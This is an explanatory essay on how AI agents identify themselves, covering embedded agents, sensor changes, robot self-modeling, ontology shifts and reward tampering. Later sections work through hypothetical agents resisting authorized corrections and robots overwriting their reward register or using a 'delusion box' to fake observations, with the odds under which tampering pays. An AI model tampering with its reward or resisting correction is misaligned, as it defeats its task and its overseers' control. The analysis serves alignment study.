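Orseau and Ring describe an agent in a cellular automaton such as the Game of Life. The agent starts as a square of cells. Its utility is 1 as long as a certain pattern inside it, which they call its heart, survives, and 0 otherwise. Gliders, small patterns that travel across the grid, can destroy the heart.

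To see how the equation works, suppose that only steps 2 and 3 count, with weights of 0.6 and 0.4, and that a destroyed heart never forms again. One program sits still, and its heart has a 50 percent chance of surviving each step. Another dodges the gliders, which raises the chance to 90 percent. Their values are

0.5 × (0.6 + 0.5 × 0.4) = 0.40

0.9 × (0.6 + 0.9 × 0.4) ≈ 0.86,

so the program that dodges is better. It doesn't need a description of its heart, or of the utility function, to be the best choice.

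The initial program occupies a definite square. Once the cells around the square affect those inside it, the boundary between agent and environment may blur or disappear. Orseau and Ring therefore suggest treating each later $\pi_t$ as a window onto the part of the environment that the utility function evaluates. The agent and its heart can move away from their original cells, and the window can be as large as the whole grid.

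In this theory, a repair such as fitting a new chip is an ordinary transition from one state of the agent to the next, and $\rho$ gives its probability. The best initial program is one that does well with likely repairs taken into account. Nobody has to update a self-pointer, because the equation doesn't require the agent to have one.

But the designers still have to write a utility function that recognizes the heart. If the function checks only the original cells, the utility drops to 0 when the heart drifts one cell east, even though the heart is intact, so a good program would avoid moving even to dodge a glider. If the function accepts a heart anywhere on the grid, the program can build another heart in a quiet corner and abandon the original. The designers face the same choice between a particular object and a kind of object, but now they make it in the utility function.

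Orseau and Ring list "Who is the agent?" among the questions their framework makes it possible to discuss, but leave it open. They also admit that they know far too little about $\rho$, which stands for the universe we live in, to solve the equation.

### A sensor that nobody planned for

If a technician plugs a thermometer into port 9 of the warehouse robot, a hard-coded list of inputs still names only the old sensors. The temperature readings reach the computer, but the program doesn't treat them as observations. The old pointers remain correct, but the robot gains nothing from the thermometer.

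Suppose the designers add port 9 to the list. The robot has no past temperature readings and no rule for using new ones. If its camera reports only "clear" or "blocked" and it can only drive or wait, there are four possible policies. With a thermometer that reports "cool" or "hot", it can receive four combinations of readings, and there are sixteen possible policies. The old policy specifies what to do when the aisle is clear, but not when the aisle is clear and the robot is hot. The robot could keep the old policy and ignore the temperature. To benefit from the thermometer, it has to choose among all sixteen, which requires some idea of what the thermometer measures.

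This problem came up in an online exchange about updateless decision theory. An updateless agent picks a whole policy at once. It considers what would happen, in every world that might contain its decision procedure, if that procedure used the policy. A defender of the theory argued that the agent needs no special bridge rules, because consequences for physical objects follow from facts about what its procedure outputs. A critic asked how the agent would remap its inputs after gaining a sensor. The policies in the theory's equation are maps from sequences of sensory input to actions, so someone must already have settled what counts as input.

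The defender had described a pre-processor that encodes the agent's sensory data digitally and passes them to the decision procedure, and he saw no need to handle cases without such a boundary. The critic considered treating the upgrade as the agent building a successor with the new sensor, but this runs into unsolved problems about how an agent can trust a successor that reasons as it does. He found it more natural to use a bridge hypothesis, which would let the agent treat any event in its computer's memory as an observation, though he doubted that this would fit well with the updateless equation as he wrote it. Another participant replied that his own version already gives input channels and other events in memory a similar status.

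The pre-processor works well for sensors that the designers expect. The designers can include port 9 from the beginning, with "nothing connected" as one of its possible readings, and the agent can then choose a policy that covers what to do if the port later gives a different reading. This doesn't help with a sensor that connects in a way the designers never listed.

The agent may also need to know whether the new sensor belongs to its body, for example to decide what to protect. One possible test is whether it can control what the sensor reports. The psychology paper *Environment-Related and Body-Related Components of the Minimal Self* (Liesner and Kunde, 2021) argues that control isn't enough. When people move their eyes to the left, everything they see shifts, but they don't take everything they see for part of themselves. People who control a rubber hand don't feel that it is theirs if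 it lies in an anatomically implausible position.

Liesner and Kunde think that an agent also needs private signals, which only its own body can produce and only the agent receives. For robots, they mention joint readings and pressure readings from an artificial skin as candidates. On this view, a warehouse robot shouldn't treat a ceiling camera as part of its body merely because it can change the picture by driving past. Their claim about artificial agents is a hypothesis based largely on human psychology. Private signals also depend on the wiring, because a technician could send another robot's pressure readings over the network to 0417 alone.

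### Robots that learn their own shape

Engineers have traditionally given robots a fixed body model, which contains the length of every link and the axis of every joint. If an accident bends the last link of a robot arm by 10 degrees at its base, and that link is 20 centimeters long, the tip will be about 3.5 centimeters from its position in the model until somebody corrects the model.

A robot that recalibrates keeps the form of its model but re-estimates the numbers in it. *Learning body models* (2021), a thesis from the Czech Technical University in Prague, describes robots that do this by touching and watching themselves, without outside measuring equipment. A robot could correct the length of a link this way, but it couldn't add a joint missing from the model.

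*Resilient Machines Through Continuous Self-Modeling* (Bongard, Zykov and Lipson, 2006) describes an early experiment in which a four-legged robot recovered from damage by building a model of itself. The robot compared the results of its movements with results from a simulator and searched for a body structure that fit (*Body models in humans, animals, and robots*, 2020). The engineers built the simulator, so they determined which kinds of bodies and worlds the robot could consider.

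Bongard told Scientific American that a planetary rover can't try hundreds of thousands of movements after an injury, because it might damage itself further or fall off a cliff. His team programmed the robot to select its actions carefully and make as few movements as possible.

In *Full-Body Visual Self-Modeling of Robot Morphologies*, Chen, Kwiatkowski and colleagues (2021) later used images to train a model to predict which points in space a robot occupies in a given pose. The model was accurate to about one percent of the robot's workspace, but it relied on five carefully calibrated depth cameras.

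*Teaching Robots to Build Simulations of Themselves* (Hu, Lin and Lipson, 2023; published in *Nature Machine Intelligence* in February 2025) trained a robot's model of itself with a single ordinary color camera. The robot was an arm with four joints, 439 millimeters tall, standing one meter from the camera. The camera took pictures of 100 by 100 pixels as the arm moved through many poses. The researchers used 10,000 pictures to train and validate the model and another 2,000 to test it.

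For any point in space and any set of joint angles, the model predicts whether the arm occupies the point and whether the arm would be visible to the camera there. A program combines these predictions into a silhouette, compares it with the arm's silhouette in the real picture and adjusts the model to reduce the difference. The finished model takes up 333 kilobytes. The arm could use it to follow a spiral path and avoid obstacles whose positions the researchers had supplied.

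To imitate damage, Hu and colleagues replaced one of the arm's links with a bent, 3D-printed one. The model's silhouettes no longer matched the pictures, which revealed that something had changed. They then retrained the model with 10, 100, 1,000 or 10,000 new pictures, and its predictions moved back toward the arm's real shape. They measured its accuracy on 2D images because they had no direct measurements of the arm's 3D shape.

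The program learned the arm's shape, but the researchers had already told it which object was the arm. They painted the arm black and blue, put it in front of a plain background and used color to separate it from everything else. The self-pointer was in effect the rule "the black and blue pixels are me". If a technician in a dark blue sleeve had reached into view, the program might have taken the sleeve for part of the arm. The researchers also fixed the camera's position relative to the arm and the axes of the first two joints, and sensors supplied the joint angles.

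Lipson's laboratory also tested a walking robot with 12 motors and a single outward-facing camera on its body. *Egocentric Visual Self-Modeling for Autonomous Robot Dynamics Prediction and Adaptation* (2022, published in *npj Robotics* in 2025) describes how the robot learned to predict its own movements without prior knowledge of its shape. The researchers tested the learned model on basic locomotion tasks. In 2025, researchers at MIT reached a similar result with a different method. Their system learns through vision alone how a robot's body responds to commands, according to MIT EECS's *Robot, know thyself*.

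These experiments give strong reason not to fix the body's measurements permanently, but much less reason to drop fixed channels or fixed rules for identifying the body, because the learning depends on them. A technician who knows the new length of a link can also enter it directly, while a robot that relearns its shape has to collect new data first.

### Can maintainers reissue the pointer?

An obvious response to most of these problems is to have whoever changes the hardware also update the pointer. This works well for planned repairs. A technician who fits a new camera can enter its serial number in the configuration file, so the robot doesn't need to work out what counts as part of its body.

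Accidents are harder to handle because the change may go unnoticed. In The Engineer's *robots learn resilience by observing their motions*, Hu imagines a robot arm at a car factory that gets knocked out of alignment, watches itself, adjusts its movements and goes on welding. This example describes a hope for the technology, not a test result. A factory could also combine the two approaches, using a learned model to detect the mismatch and a maintainer to decide what to change.

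Someone must also decide who may write the new pointer. If anyone on the network can write it, an attacker can make robot 0417 use robot 0418's position on the map. If only the manufacturer can write it, the robot may become impossible to repair when the manufacturer goes out of business. If the agent can write it, the pointer is no longer hard-coded, and an agent whose pointer identifies its reward register may redirect it to a register whose value is easier to raise.

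The agent may resist even an authorized update. The robot that values the number on its old chip expects to lose 150 units if a technician redirects its goal to the new chip. After the update it would value the new number and would not object to the change, but it decides whether to cooperate while it still has the old goal.

Taking the hardware out of the goal helps, but an agent that is certain of its location may still have a reason to oppose repairs. Suppose an agent wants only to deliver parcels and can't doubt that it is in unit 0417, so it never has to check. A technician has moved its program to unit 0418 and now wants to correct the pointer. The agent will believe that the correction is an error that will make it plan from the wrong aisle and deliver fewer parcels, which gives it a reason to oppose the change. It would not have this reason if it treated the pointer as a setting that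 its maintainers may know more about than it does.

Orseau and Ring mention a protocol for the Gödel Machine, a design for a program that can rewrite itself. Outsiders could propose new code with a proof that it improves expected value, and the machine could adopt the code after verifying the proof. This would protect it from some harmful updates. But the machine judges expected value by its current goal, so a machine that values its old chip would also reject a harmless correction to that goal.

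An agent may not be able to tell from its memory whether that memory has been rewritten. In *Memory Issues of Intelligent Agents*, Orseau and Ring study agents whose record of past actions and observations can be altered by the environment. An agent can prove that a record is false if it contains an action the agent wouldn't have taken, but the environment can easily avoid leaving such evidence. For example, it could let the agent act normally for ten steps, delete the last five from the record, change the last remaining observation and let the agent continue from there. The record looks genuine because the agent really chose every action in it, and the environment can do this repeatedly, without limit.

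A reliable clock would expose the missing steps, but Orseau and Ring argue informally that some environments could still deceive a reward-seeking agent infinitely often by replacing steps instead of deleting them. An agent that acts only to gain knowledge would be harder to fool, because its actions are harder to predict.

Erasing memory can provably defeat any agent that never acts at random. Suppose maintainers reset a robot's memory to the same state every morning, and the robot must then choose between two aisles, one of which is blocked. If the robot always makes the same choice from the same memory, and that choice is wrong, it will drive into the blocked aisle every day. A robot that chooses by tossing a coin will get through about half the time.

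Since memory can't authenticate an update, maintainers would have to prove their authority another way, such as with a cryptographic signature that the robot checks against a stored key. The key and the checking program also sit on hardware that may need replacing. If a technician replaces the chip that holds the key without transferring the key, the robot will reject the next genuine update. If anyone with physical access to the robot can install a new key, the signature protects the pointer only from people without that access.

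## What does the pointer refer to when the agent's picture of physics changes?

A self-pointer can go wrong even when the hardware stays the same, if the agent undergoes an ontology shift, which is a change in the basic objects and variables of its world-model. A pointer written in the old model's terms may refer to nothing in the new one, or to several things. Suppose new planning software for the warehouse lists 40 chassis, 60 arms and 90 batteries instead of robots. A pointer to "unit 0417" would then no longer match anything on the list.

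### Nine tiles where there was one

Cai began as the black center tile of a three-by-three grid. In *Bridge Collapse*, Bensinger redraws this world as a nine-by-nine grid in which Cai is the central block of nine tiles. Finer patterns inside the tiles carry out its reasoning. Its sensor is on the left, say at row 5, column 4, and its motor is on the right, say at row 5, column 6.

Suppose Cai discovers all this after its designers have hard-coded "I am the center tile" and told it to keep itself intact while turning as many other tiles gray as it can. "The center tile" then has at least seven possible translations.

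| Reading of "the center tile" | Where it is in the new grid | What Cai protects |
|---|---|---|
| the tile in the middle of the grid | row 5, column 5 | one tile inside its body |
| the tile in row 2, column 2 | row 2, column 2 | a tile outside its body |
| the area the old tile covered | rows 4–6, columns 4–6 | its whole body |
| the part that receives its data | row 5, column 4 | its sensor |
| the part that carries out its commands | row 5, column 6 | its motor |
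| the part that does its reasoning | whichever fine patterns compute | those patterns, wherever they are |
| a black tile with no parts | nowhere | nothing |

The most literal readings of the pointer are the most harmful. If Cai is only the tile in row 5, column 5, the other eight tiles of its body count as "other tiles", and Cai would get closer to its goal by turning them gray. Bensinger compares changing the color of Cai's tiles to changing a human brain from solid to gas. If Cai keeps the old coordinates, it guards a tile in what used to be the northwest corner, a part of the world it never sensed.

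Protecting the whole block seems the obvious choice, since the old tile turned out to be made of it. *Rescuing the utility function*, a page on the AI alignment site Arbital, defends this approach as a general default. If X turns out to be made of Y, one should value Y in the way one valued X. Someone who valued warmth for its own sake should still value it after learning that heat is the disordered motion of particles. The page concedes that some cases are harder. Someone who valued the "heat" of chili peppers and the heat of a fireplace as one thing would have to decide what to do after learning that they are two different things. Cai faces a similar problem because the old tile sensed, acted and reasoned, and different parts of the block now do each of these.

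A bad translation matters less if Cai can learn its own bridge rules, because it will protect its sensor to achieve its goal, regardless of what its self-pointer marks. The translation matters most when the goal mentions Cai or when the designers have fixed the bridge rules as well.

### De Blanc's translation method

In *Ontological Crises in Artificial Agents' Value Systems* (2011), de Blanc looks for a systematic way to carry a goal from an old model to a new one. His models have a finite number of hidden states. At each step the agent sends a command, the world moves to a new state, and the agent gets a sensor reading that depends on that state. The goal is a utility function *U* that assigns a number to each state of the old model.

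De Blanc's method builds a mapping φ from new states to old ones. A new state may not correspond to a single old state, so φ assigns a probability to each old state. The value of a new state is the average of the old states' values, weighted by these probabilities. De Blanc wants φ to depend only on how the two models behave, not on the names of their states. If the models have the same structure, φ should match their states exactly, and if their structures are nearly the same, the match should be nearly exact.

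To get this, he adds a second mapping from old states to new ones. He calls it φ⁻¹, although it may not be an exact inverse. With both mappings, each model can stand in for the other. To predict what a command does in the new model, translate the current state into the old model, apply the command there and translate the result back. The method chooses the two mappings that make such predictions as accurate as possible, by minimizing

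$$\sum_{x} D(T_1^x \,\|\, \phi^{-1}T_0^x\phi) + D(A_1 \,\|\, A_0\phi) + \sum_{x} D(T_0^x \,\|\, \phi T_1^x\phi^{-1}) + D(A_0 \,\|\, A_1\phi^{-1})$$

- $T_0^x$ and $T_1^x$ are tables of how command $x$ changes the state in the old and new models.
- $A_0$ and $A_1$ are tables of which sensor reading each state produces.
- $D$ is the Kullback–Leibler divergence, added up over the columns of a table. It measures how badly an approximate set of probabilities predicts the true one, and is 0 when they agree.

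(The two sensor terms follow de Blanc's explanation in words. His printed formula multiplies them by an extra table of the wrong size.)

His example is a corridor that the agent believes has four cells. It can step left or right, it can see whether it is at the left end, the right end or neither, and its goal is to stand at the right end. Then it learns that the corridor has five cells. De Blanc's program started from random mappings and improved them in small steps. It got stuck at different answers on different runs, and the best of ten was this:

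| New cell | Old cell |
|---|---|
| 1 | 1 |
| 2 | 2 |
| 3 | 2 (probability 0.503) or 3 (probability 0.496) |
| 4 | 3 |
| 5 | 4 |

The right end maps to the right end, so the agent goes there as expected. The mapping is less accurate in the middle. If the agent steps right from new cell 3, it is certain to reach new cell 4. In the old model, it starts in old cell 2 or 3 and moves to old cell 3 or 4. It reaches old cell 3 with a probability of 0.503, and the mapping back sends old cell 3 to new cell 4 with a probability of 0.715, so the translated prediction gives the correct answer a probability of only 0.503 × 0.715 ≈ 0.36. When the true result is certain, the divergence is the logarithm of 1 divided by this probability, here about 1.5 bits. No mapping could remove every such error, because a four-cell model can't behave exactly like a five-cell one.

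The split also affects goals about the middle of the corridor. If the agent had wanted to stand in old cell 3, one step from the right end, new cell 4 would be worth 1 and new cell 3, in the middle, would be worth 0.496.

### What the method leaves open for a self-pointer

The same procedure can carry over some self-pointers. If a robot's commands move one machine but not another identical one, the old model's tables record the difference. A mapping that swapped the two machines would predict that the wrong one moves, and the formula would penalize it.

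But the method can't distinguish between objects that relate to the agent's commands and readings in the same way. Suppose a robot's casing contains two sealed memory chips, each holding a 0 or a 1, and the self-pointer marks the first as "my backup". No command affects either chip, no sensor reads them, and each flips at random at the same rate. A mapping that keeps the chips in order and one that swaps them both score a perfect 0, so the program will settle on whichever it reaches first. This follows from De Blanc's decision to make the names of states irrelevant, which is sensible for most purposes but is a problem when a self-pointer is only a name.

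Cai's case raises a different difficulty, since φ translates states of the whole world and Cai needs to translate an object. With three colors, nine tiles have 19,683 possible states and 81 tiles have about 4.4 × 10³⁸, so the full table for φ would have roughly 10⁴³ entries. De Blanc says that his method isn't practical for large models. Even with the table, Cai would know only which old picture each new arrangement resembles. It could change one small tile at a time and check whether the translated center tile changes, but this test can fail. Suppose the old center counts as black whenever at least five of the nine small tiles are black. If all nine are black, the center stays black when any one of them changes, and Cai would conclude that none of them belongs to it.

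De Blanc also assumes the lists of possible commands and readings stay fixed, and leaves open what to do when someone replaces a sensor or motor. His method therefore requires pointers to the agent's channels and can't supply them.

### Finding an object in a model nobody wrote

De Blanc's calculation requires someone to have both models in readable form. In *Diamond maximizer* (2015), Yudkowsky considers a case where nobody has both. He asks how to specify an agent with vast computing power that would make as much diamond as possible. Diamond consists of carbon atoms each bonded to four others, so the goal seems exact, but Arbital's companion page, *Ontology identification problem*, distinguishes two obstacles. The designers may not know what carbon atoms are ultimately made of, and even if they do, they may not know how the agent's learned model represents them.

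AIXI shows how serious the second obstacle is. Its designers know what each hypothetical program's output means, because that output has to match the camera's signal. But they have no general way to look inside the program and count the diamonds, even if it contains a perfect simulation of the room. A pointer to "my camera" or "my memory chip" has the same problem, because even if the program simulates the chip, no label marks which part of the program that is.

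In *Model-based Utility Functions* (2012), Hibbard proposes giving the agent a description instead of a location. The agent learns a model of its environment, then searches the model for whatever fits the description. His main example is a world with three switches, *s*, *r* and *v*. At each step, *r* copies the previous value of *s*, *v* copies the previous value of *r*, and *s* turns on if exactly one of *r* and *v* was on at the previous step. One time in a hundred, *s* does the opposite. The agent sees *s* and *v* but not *r*, and earns a point whenever its action matches "the environment variable that is not observed".

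The two visible switches usually go through a cycle of seven steps. They have only four combinations, so the agent has to infer a third switch to explain the cycle. The description then matches that third switch, whatever its label in the learned model. The designers had to know that the world contained exactly one unobserved switch, but not how the agent would represent it.

A pointer of this kind also gives the agent a reason to look after its sensors. Hibbard lets the agent overwrite its own observations and shows that it won't, because it would then predict *r* less accurately and earn fewer points. In his other example, the target is the variable the agent observes, which keeps its value for four steps and then takes a random one. An agent that keeps watching is right three times out of four and guesses the fourth time, for an average of 0.75 + 0.125 = 0.875. An agent that blinds itself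 averages 0.5.

Hibbard acknowledges that a description may match nothing or several things, and that the match may change as the agent learns. If engineers add a sensor that reads *r* directly, the world no longer contains an unobserved switch. If the agent discovers a second hidden switch, the description matches both. He proves that, under certain assumptions, his agent would never choose to rewrite its goal, but the same words can still refer to something else after the agent revises its model. The description also depends on a simpler self-pointer, because "not observed" makes sense only to an agent that already knows which lines carry its observations.

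### When retraining reshuffles the variables

An engineer who works with a neural network may skip the description and point directly at a latent variable, a quantity that the model infers instead of receiving as data. Suppose a robot's trained model has two latent variables, and tests show that the first tracks the robot's position and the second its battery charge. When the robot is at position 3 with a charge of 7, their values are 3 and 7. The engineer writes "latent 1 is my position" into the planning software.

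After retraining, the model might store the sum and the difference instead, so that the latents are 10 and −4. The original values can still be recovered, since (10 − 4)/2 = 3 and (10 + 4)/2 = 7, and the model makes the same predictions as before. But the planning software now places the robot at position 10, and checking the model's predictions wouldn't reveal the error.

Retraining for a different purpose can also remove the information the pointer relies on. *Latent State Design for World Models under Sufficiency Constraints* (2026) sorts the latent states of world models into six roles, such as predicting what comes next, representing what the agent can control and storing what it must remember. The information a latent state keeps depends on its role. If a model keeps only what the agent can control, a pointer to a sealed backup chip may have nothing to refer to.

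Some latents do survive, and Wentworth and Lorell (2025), in *Natural Latents*, prove which ones are guaranteed to. They consider two models that make the same predictions about some observable data, which both divide into the same two parts. In each model, the latents must account for everything the two parts have in common. They ask when the builder of one model can be sure that its latent is a function of the other model's latents, whatever those are. This holds exactly when the latent meets two conditions:

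1. Mediation: once the value of the latent is known, neither part of the data gives any further information about the other.
2. Redundancy: each part of the data is enough by itself to determine the latent.

One example is the temperature of a gas, measured in two chunks that are far apart. Either chunk is enough to determine the temperature, and given the temperature, the details of one chunk provide no information about the details of the other. Redundancy is necessary because the other model could use only the first part of the data as its latent, or only the second. A latent that is sure to be recoverable from any model must therefore be recoverable from each part alone.

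For a self-pointer, the two models can be the same robot's model before and after retraining. Suppose the robot has a latent for the color of its arm. If any hour of video shows the arm clearly, the color meets the redundancy condition. If the color also accounts for everything two separate hours have in common, the guarantee applies. The state of one memory cell is a much worse candidate, since most of the robot's data contain no information about it. A latent that marks "the cell that holds my reward" could vanish or merge with other latents, even though the new model predicts the video as well as the old one did.

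The theorem also holds approximately. For example, each of two separate sets of a thousand tosses usually reveals which side a biased coin favors, but not its exact bias. Coarse facts are more likely to carry over than precise ones. Wentworth and Lorell cite evidence that different neural networks largely converge on similar internal representations, so the guarantee may understate how often translation works in practice. Even when a translation exists, someone still has to find the new variables and connect the pointer to them.

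### A camera outside the universe

A fixed vocabulary for physics causes stranger errors. A thought experiment on Arbital involves a version of AIXI that considers only universes made of indivisible atoms, as in physics before the discovery of the nucleus. The designers also fix the bridge rule, so the agent always works out what its webcam shows from atoms and light striking the webcam. The agent then sees the results of quantum physics experiments.

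No universe of plain atoms would naturally behave this way, but such a universe could contain an enormous computer that simulates quantum physics and sends the results to the webcam. This is the simplest hypothesis the agent can consider that fits, so the agent will try to make diamonds in the supposed universe outside the simulation. It would behave the same way if it believed in quarks but cared only about diamonds made of indivisible atoms.

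The agent is also wrong about its own body. Under the fixed bridge rule, its webcam is made of plain atoms, so the agent concludes that the webcam is outside the simulation, attached to the giant computer. It believes the laboratory it sees, including the machine it actually runs on, is simulated. If an engineer walks up to that machine with a screwdriver, the agent has no reason to think its own hardware is in danger.

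A commenter on *Bridge Collapse* warned against building any particular physics into an agent, since designers who built in waves and particles might find that the world is made of strings. Bensinger agreed that this is a serious problem, and said that designers at the start of the 20th century might have thought it safe to build in atoms. But he doubted that anyone can specify an agent that is open to every kind of theory, because the designers must at least decide what counts as a theory.

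The commenter's main worry was that the world could be a simulation, run in a universe with quite different laws. Suppose the warehouse robot's goal is to raise the number in "the physical memory cell at 0x10 on chip 88213", and it discovers that the chip, the warehouse and the robot are all simulated. A host computer in some outer world stores the number.

The robot can go on delivering parcels whether the phrase refers to the simulated cell or to the host's memory, because each delivery raises the number in both. If the host's operators move the simulation to a new computer and switch the old one off, the simulated cell continues as before, but a robot that cares about the old host's memory has lost what it was working for. If "physical" means "not simulated", no cell in the warehouse fits, and the robot may have no goal left.

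A relative pointer such as "the cell I read from" does better. It survives the discovery and the move to a new host because the robot is still reading from something. But it could refer to either the simulated cell or the host's memory, since every reading involves both. The phrase "the virtual machine's disk" is ambiguous in the same way, though by convention engineers nearly always mean the simulated disk. If an agent makes long-term plans to protect "its" memory, someone would need to specify in advance which memory that is.

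### Does a causal link settle the reference?

People who thought the Sun went around the Earth were still referring to the thing that lit up the sky, even though they described it wrongly. An agent's pointer could similarly refer to whatever causes certain data, rather than to an object defined in the terms of one model. Arbital suggests that an agent might identify diamonds as the causes of pictures of diamonds. A designer could likewise define a robot's camera as whatever causes the numbers on a certain input line.

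This handles the retrained network well, because the camera still sends its signal down the same cable even though the two latents changed their meaning. But the agent needs a model in which it can look up causes. Arbital mentions dynamic Bayesian networks, which explicitly list which variables influence which others from one step to the next. One of AIXI's arbitrary programs may have no such list. Even a causal network could turn out to be simulating another program, and the causes the agent wanted would be hidden inside that program.

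Cai's new grid causes more trouble. In the old model, the western neighbor directly caused Cai's western reading. In the new one, the neighboring tile affects the sensor, and the sensor affects the tiles that do the reasoning. If the pointer means "the immediate cause of my reading", it used to refer to a tile outside Cai and now refers to Cai's own sensor. If Cai wanted to turn that cause gray, it would now paint over its sensor. The designers could specify two steps back instead of one, but a still finer grid would add more steps. The causal link identifies a chain of events, but not which part of the chain the pointer refers to. The simulated register has the same problem, because the simulated cell and the host's memory are both on the chain.

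An agent that reasons about very distant possibilities may even pick the wrong causal chain. Arbital attributes to the AI researcher Paul Christiano the worry that distant superintelligences could decide to simulate many agents with exactly the same data as this one. An agent that can't tell itself apart from those copies may conclude that the most probable cause of its data is a distant simulator, and the simulators could then choose what that cause is. The worry depends on reasoning about duplicates similar to that in Elga's brain race. It doesn't apply to a warehouse robot that never considers such possibilities.

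An unsigned comment on the Arbital page presents a more relaxed view. An agent that learned from its perceptions what a "programmer" is can use the same method again after its picture of physics changes. More likely, its beliefs about what the word refers to will adjust along with its other beliefs. The commenter thinks the diamond example creates the difficulty by tempting designers to write a model of the world by hand. This is convincing for objects that the agent has met in many situations, but less so when nothing in its experience separated the possible referents. For example, if Cai's teachers always said "that's you" while the sensor, the motor and the rest of the block were together, their lessons fit the sensor as well as they fit the whole body.

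MIRI points out that people keep their values through revolutions in physics because those values concern things like friends and houses, not quarks. Unit 0417 is also such an object, so no discovery about quarks will remove it from the warehouse map. But a change in the high-level description can remove it, as the list of chassis and arms did. According to Arbital, an agent is likely to find a more efficient way of representing familiar objects long before it discovers new physics.

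When several translations fit, Arbital recommends that the agent ask its programmers which to use instead of pursuing a mixture. This may not solve the problem for an advanced agent, because its definition of "programmer" may need translating too. If the agent believes that programmers are made of atoms and its new model contains only quantum fields, it may not know whom to ask. The problem is easier if the programmers can read the agent's model and keep up with its changes. A technician could mark which chassis, arms and batteries in the new list belong to the robot, but would have to check again after every update that changed the list.

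## What will an agent do if its reward is whatever one memory location contains?

Even if nobody has copied, repaired or retrained unit 0417, and its pointer to register 0x10 refers to the cell its designers intended, the pointer can cause trouble because the robot may be able to change what the cell contains. The designers chose the number in the cell to stand for delivered parcels, but a robot whose only goal is a high number has no reason to prefer raising it by delivering parcels.

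Reward tampering means raising the measured reward by altering the process that produces or stores it, instead of doing the intended task. An older name, wireheading, goes back to experiments in the 1950s in which rats could press a button to stimulate their brains' pleasure center through an electrode. *Reward Tampering Problems and Solutions in Reinforcement Learning* (Everitt, Hutter and colleagues, 2019) recounts that the rats quickly became addicted and forgot to eat and sleep.

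### From a parcel to a number

When robot 0417 puts a parcel on a shelf, a camera above the shelf takes a picture. A short program, the reward code, counts the new parcels in the picture and writes the count to register 0x10. The learner, the part of the software that adjusts the robot's behavior, then reads the register. All of these are physical things in the warehouse, and a capable enough robot could interfere with any of them.

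| Link | What normally happens | How the robot could change it |
|---|---|---|
| Shelf | a parcel arrives | take the parcel off and put it back, again and again |
| Camera | the picture shows the shelf | show the camera a video of parcels arriving |
| Reward code | the program counts new parcels | edit the program so that it always returns 10 |
| Register | the cell stores the count | write 10 into the cell directly |
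| Learner | the software reads 0x10 | make it read a cell that already holds a large number |

When the robot repeatedly puts the same parcel back, it exploits a gap in the rule, but every part of the measurement works as designed. Everitt and colleagues call this gaming and distinguish it from tampering, which they divide into two kinds. Input tampering corrupts the information that reaches the reward code, as when the robot shows the camera a video. Reward function tampering changes the code or its output, so it includes overwriting the register.

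One of their examples of input tampering is a self-driving car that discovers a bug in its GPS receiver, uses the bug to make itself appear to be at its destination and stops driving. An example of reward function tampering involves a bug in some versions of a Super Mario game that lets a player run arbitrary code by making a particular series of moves. A capable program could use that bug to set its own score.

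Whether the robot gains by redirecting the learner depends on how the designers wrote the pointer. If the goal is to raise the number in one particular cell, reading a different cell achieves nothing. A relative pointer, such as "the register I read from", works well after repairs, but it lets the robot achieve its goal either by writing a bigger number or by reading from somewhere else.

*Avoiding Wireheading with Value Reinforcement Learning* (2016) condenses the whole path into one equation:

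$$r = d_s(\check{r})$$

Here $\check{r}$ is the inner reward, which the agent never sees, and $r$ is the reward it observes. The function $d_s$ maps $\check{r}$ to $r$ when the world is in state $s$. Without tampering, $d_s$ returns its input unchanged. If the robot modifies its reward sensor to always report 1, $d_s$ returns 1 for every inner reward. The robot's actions affect $s$, so they can also affect $d_s$.

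### Ten steps and a screwdriver

Suppose a delivery takes one step and writes 1 to the register. The robot could instead open its own casing, which takes three steps and earns nothing, and then wire the register to read 10 at every step. With ten steps left, its options are

deliver: 10 × 1 = 10

overwrite: (3 × 0) + (7 × 10) = 70.

A robot that acts to get the highest total in the register will open the casing. With *n* steps left, overwriting gives a higher total than delivering if 10(*n* − 3) is more than *n*, which is true when *n* is at least 4. A robot that looks no more than three steps ahead will keep delivering.

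The robot will try overwriting even if it is unlikely to work. Suppose the overwriting works with probability *q*, and after a failed attempt the robot delivers parcels for the remaining seven steps. Overwriting is then worth 70*q* + 7(1 − *q*), which exceeds the 10 it would get from delivering parcels throughout when *q* is above 1/21, or about 5 percent. If a technician who catches the robot switches it off before it earns anything, delivering is the better choice only when the chance of getting caught is above 6/7, or about 86 percent.

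Designers could also limit the register to a maximum of 1. Overwriting would then earn only 7, while honest delivery would earn 10. But this works only if honest work nearly always earns the maximum. A robot that manages a delivery every other step expects 5 from honest work, which is less than the 7 it expects from overwriting.

An agent like AIXI would make the same calculation, but it might wreck the register with the screwdriver because it doesn't account for damage. In either case, the calculation assumes that the agent's goal is the number itself.

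### The delusion box

In *Delusion, Survival, and Intelligent Agents*, Ring and Orseau (2011) ask which ideal agents would deceive themselves if they could. They start from AIXI's setting and put a device, the delusion box, between the agent and the rest of the world. At each step, the agent sends an ordinary action and a small program for the box. The box applies the program to each observation from the world and passes the result to the agent. The initial program leaves observations unchanged, and the agent has to learn that the box exists.

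The reinforcement-learning agent, which values the reward in its observations, programs the box to replace every reward with 1, the maximum. Let *P* be its confidence that the box exists, and let *r̄* be the average reward it expects without using the box. Using the box is worth at least *P* per step. Honest work is worth at most *P* × *r̄* + (1 − *P*) × 1, on the generous assumption that it earns the maximum if there is no box. So the agent uses the box at the latest when

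*P* > 1/(2 − *r̄*).

An agent that earns an average reward of 0.5 from honest work will tamper with its reward by the time it is 67 percent sure that the box's contents determine that reward, while one that earns 0.9 may not tamper until it is 91 percent sure.

The goal-seeking agent gets its utility once, when its observations show that it has reached its goal, and the value halves with each step of delay. Suppose reaching the goal honestly takes eight steps, while faking the same observations takes three. If *P* is the agent's confidence that faking will work, faking is worth at least *P* × 2⁻³ and reaching the goal honestly is worth at most 2⁻⁸, so the agent will cheat if *P* is above 1/32, or about 3 percent. The prediction-seeking agent, which values correct predictions of its own input, can cheat even more easily by making the box produce something trivially predictable.

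Only the knowledge-seeking agent resists using the box to write its own observations. Its goal is to rule out as many possible worlds as it can, and it learns nothing about the world behind the box from observations it wrote itself. Ring and Orseau argue this for an ideal version that already knows its environment, and they expect the learning version to behave similarly.

Hibbard notes that these arguments are not complete proofs, and Ring and Orseau present most of their results as "statements" rather than theorems. The conclusion about the reinforcement learner hardly needs further proof, since the box gives the agent exactly what its utility function rewards. Ring and Orseau also suggest that a knowledge-seeking agent may be the best basis for general AI, which is much less convincing. Hibbard objects that such an agent has a very specialized goal. A warehouse robot that wanted only to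 learn would have no reason to protect the parcels and might drop them to find out what breaks.

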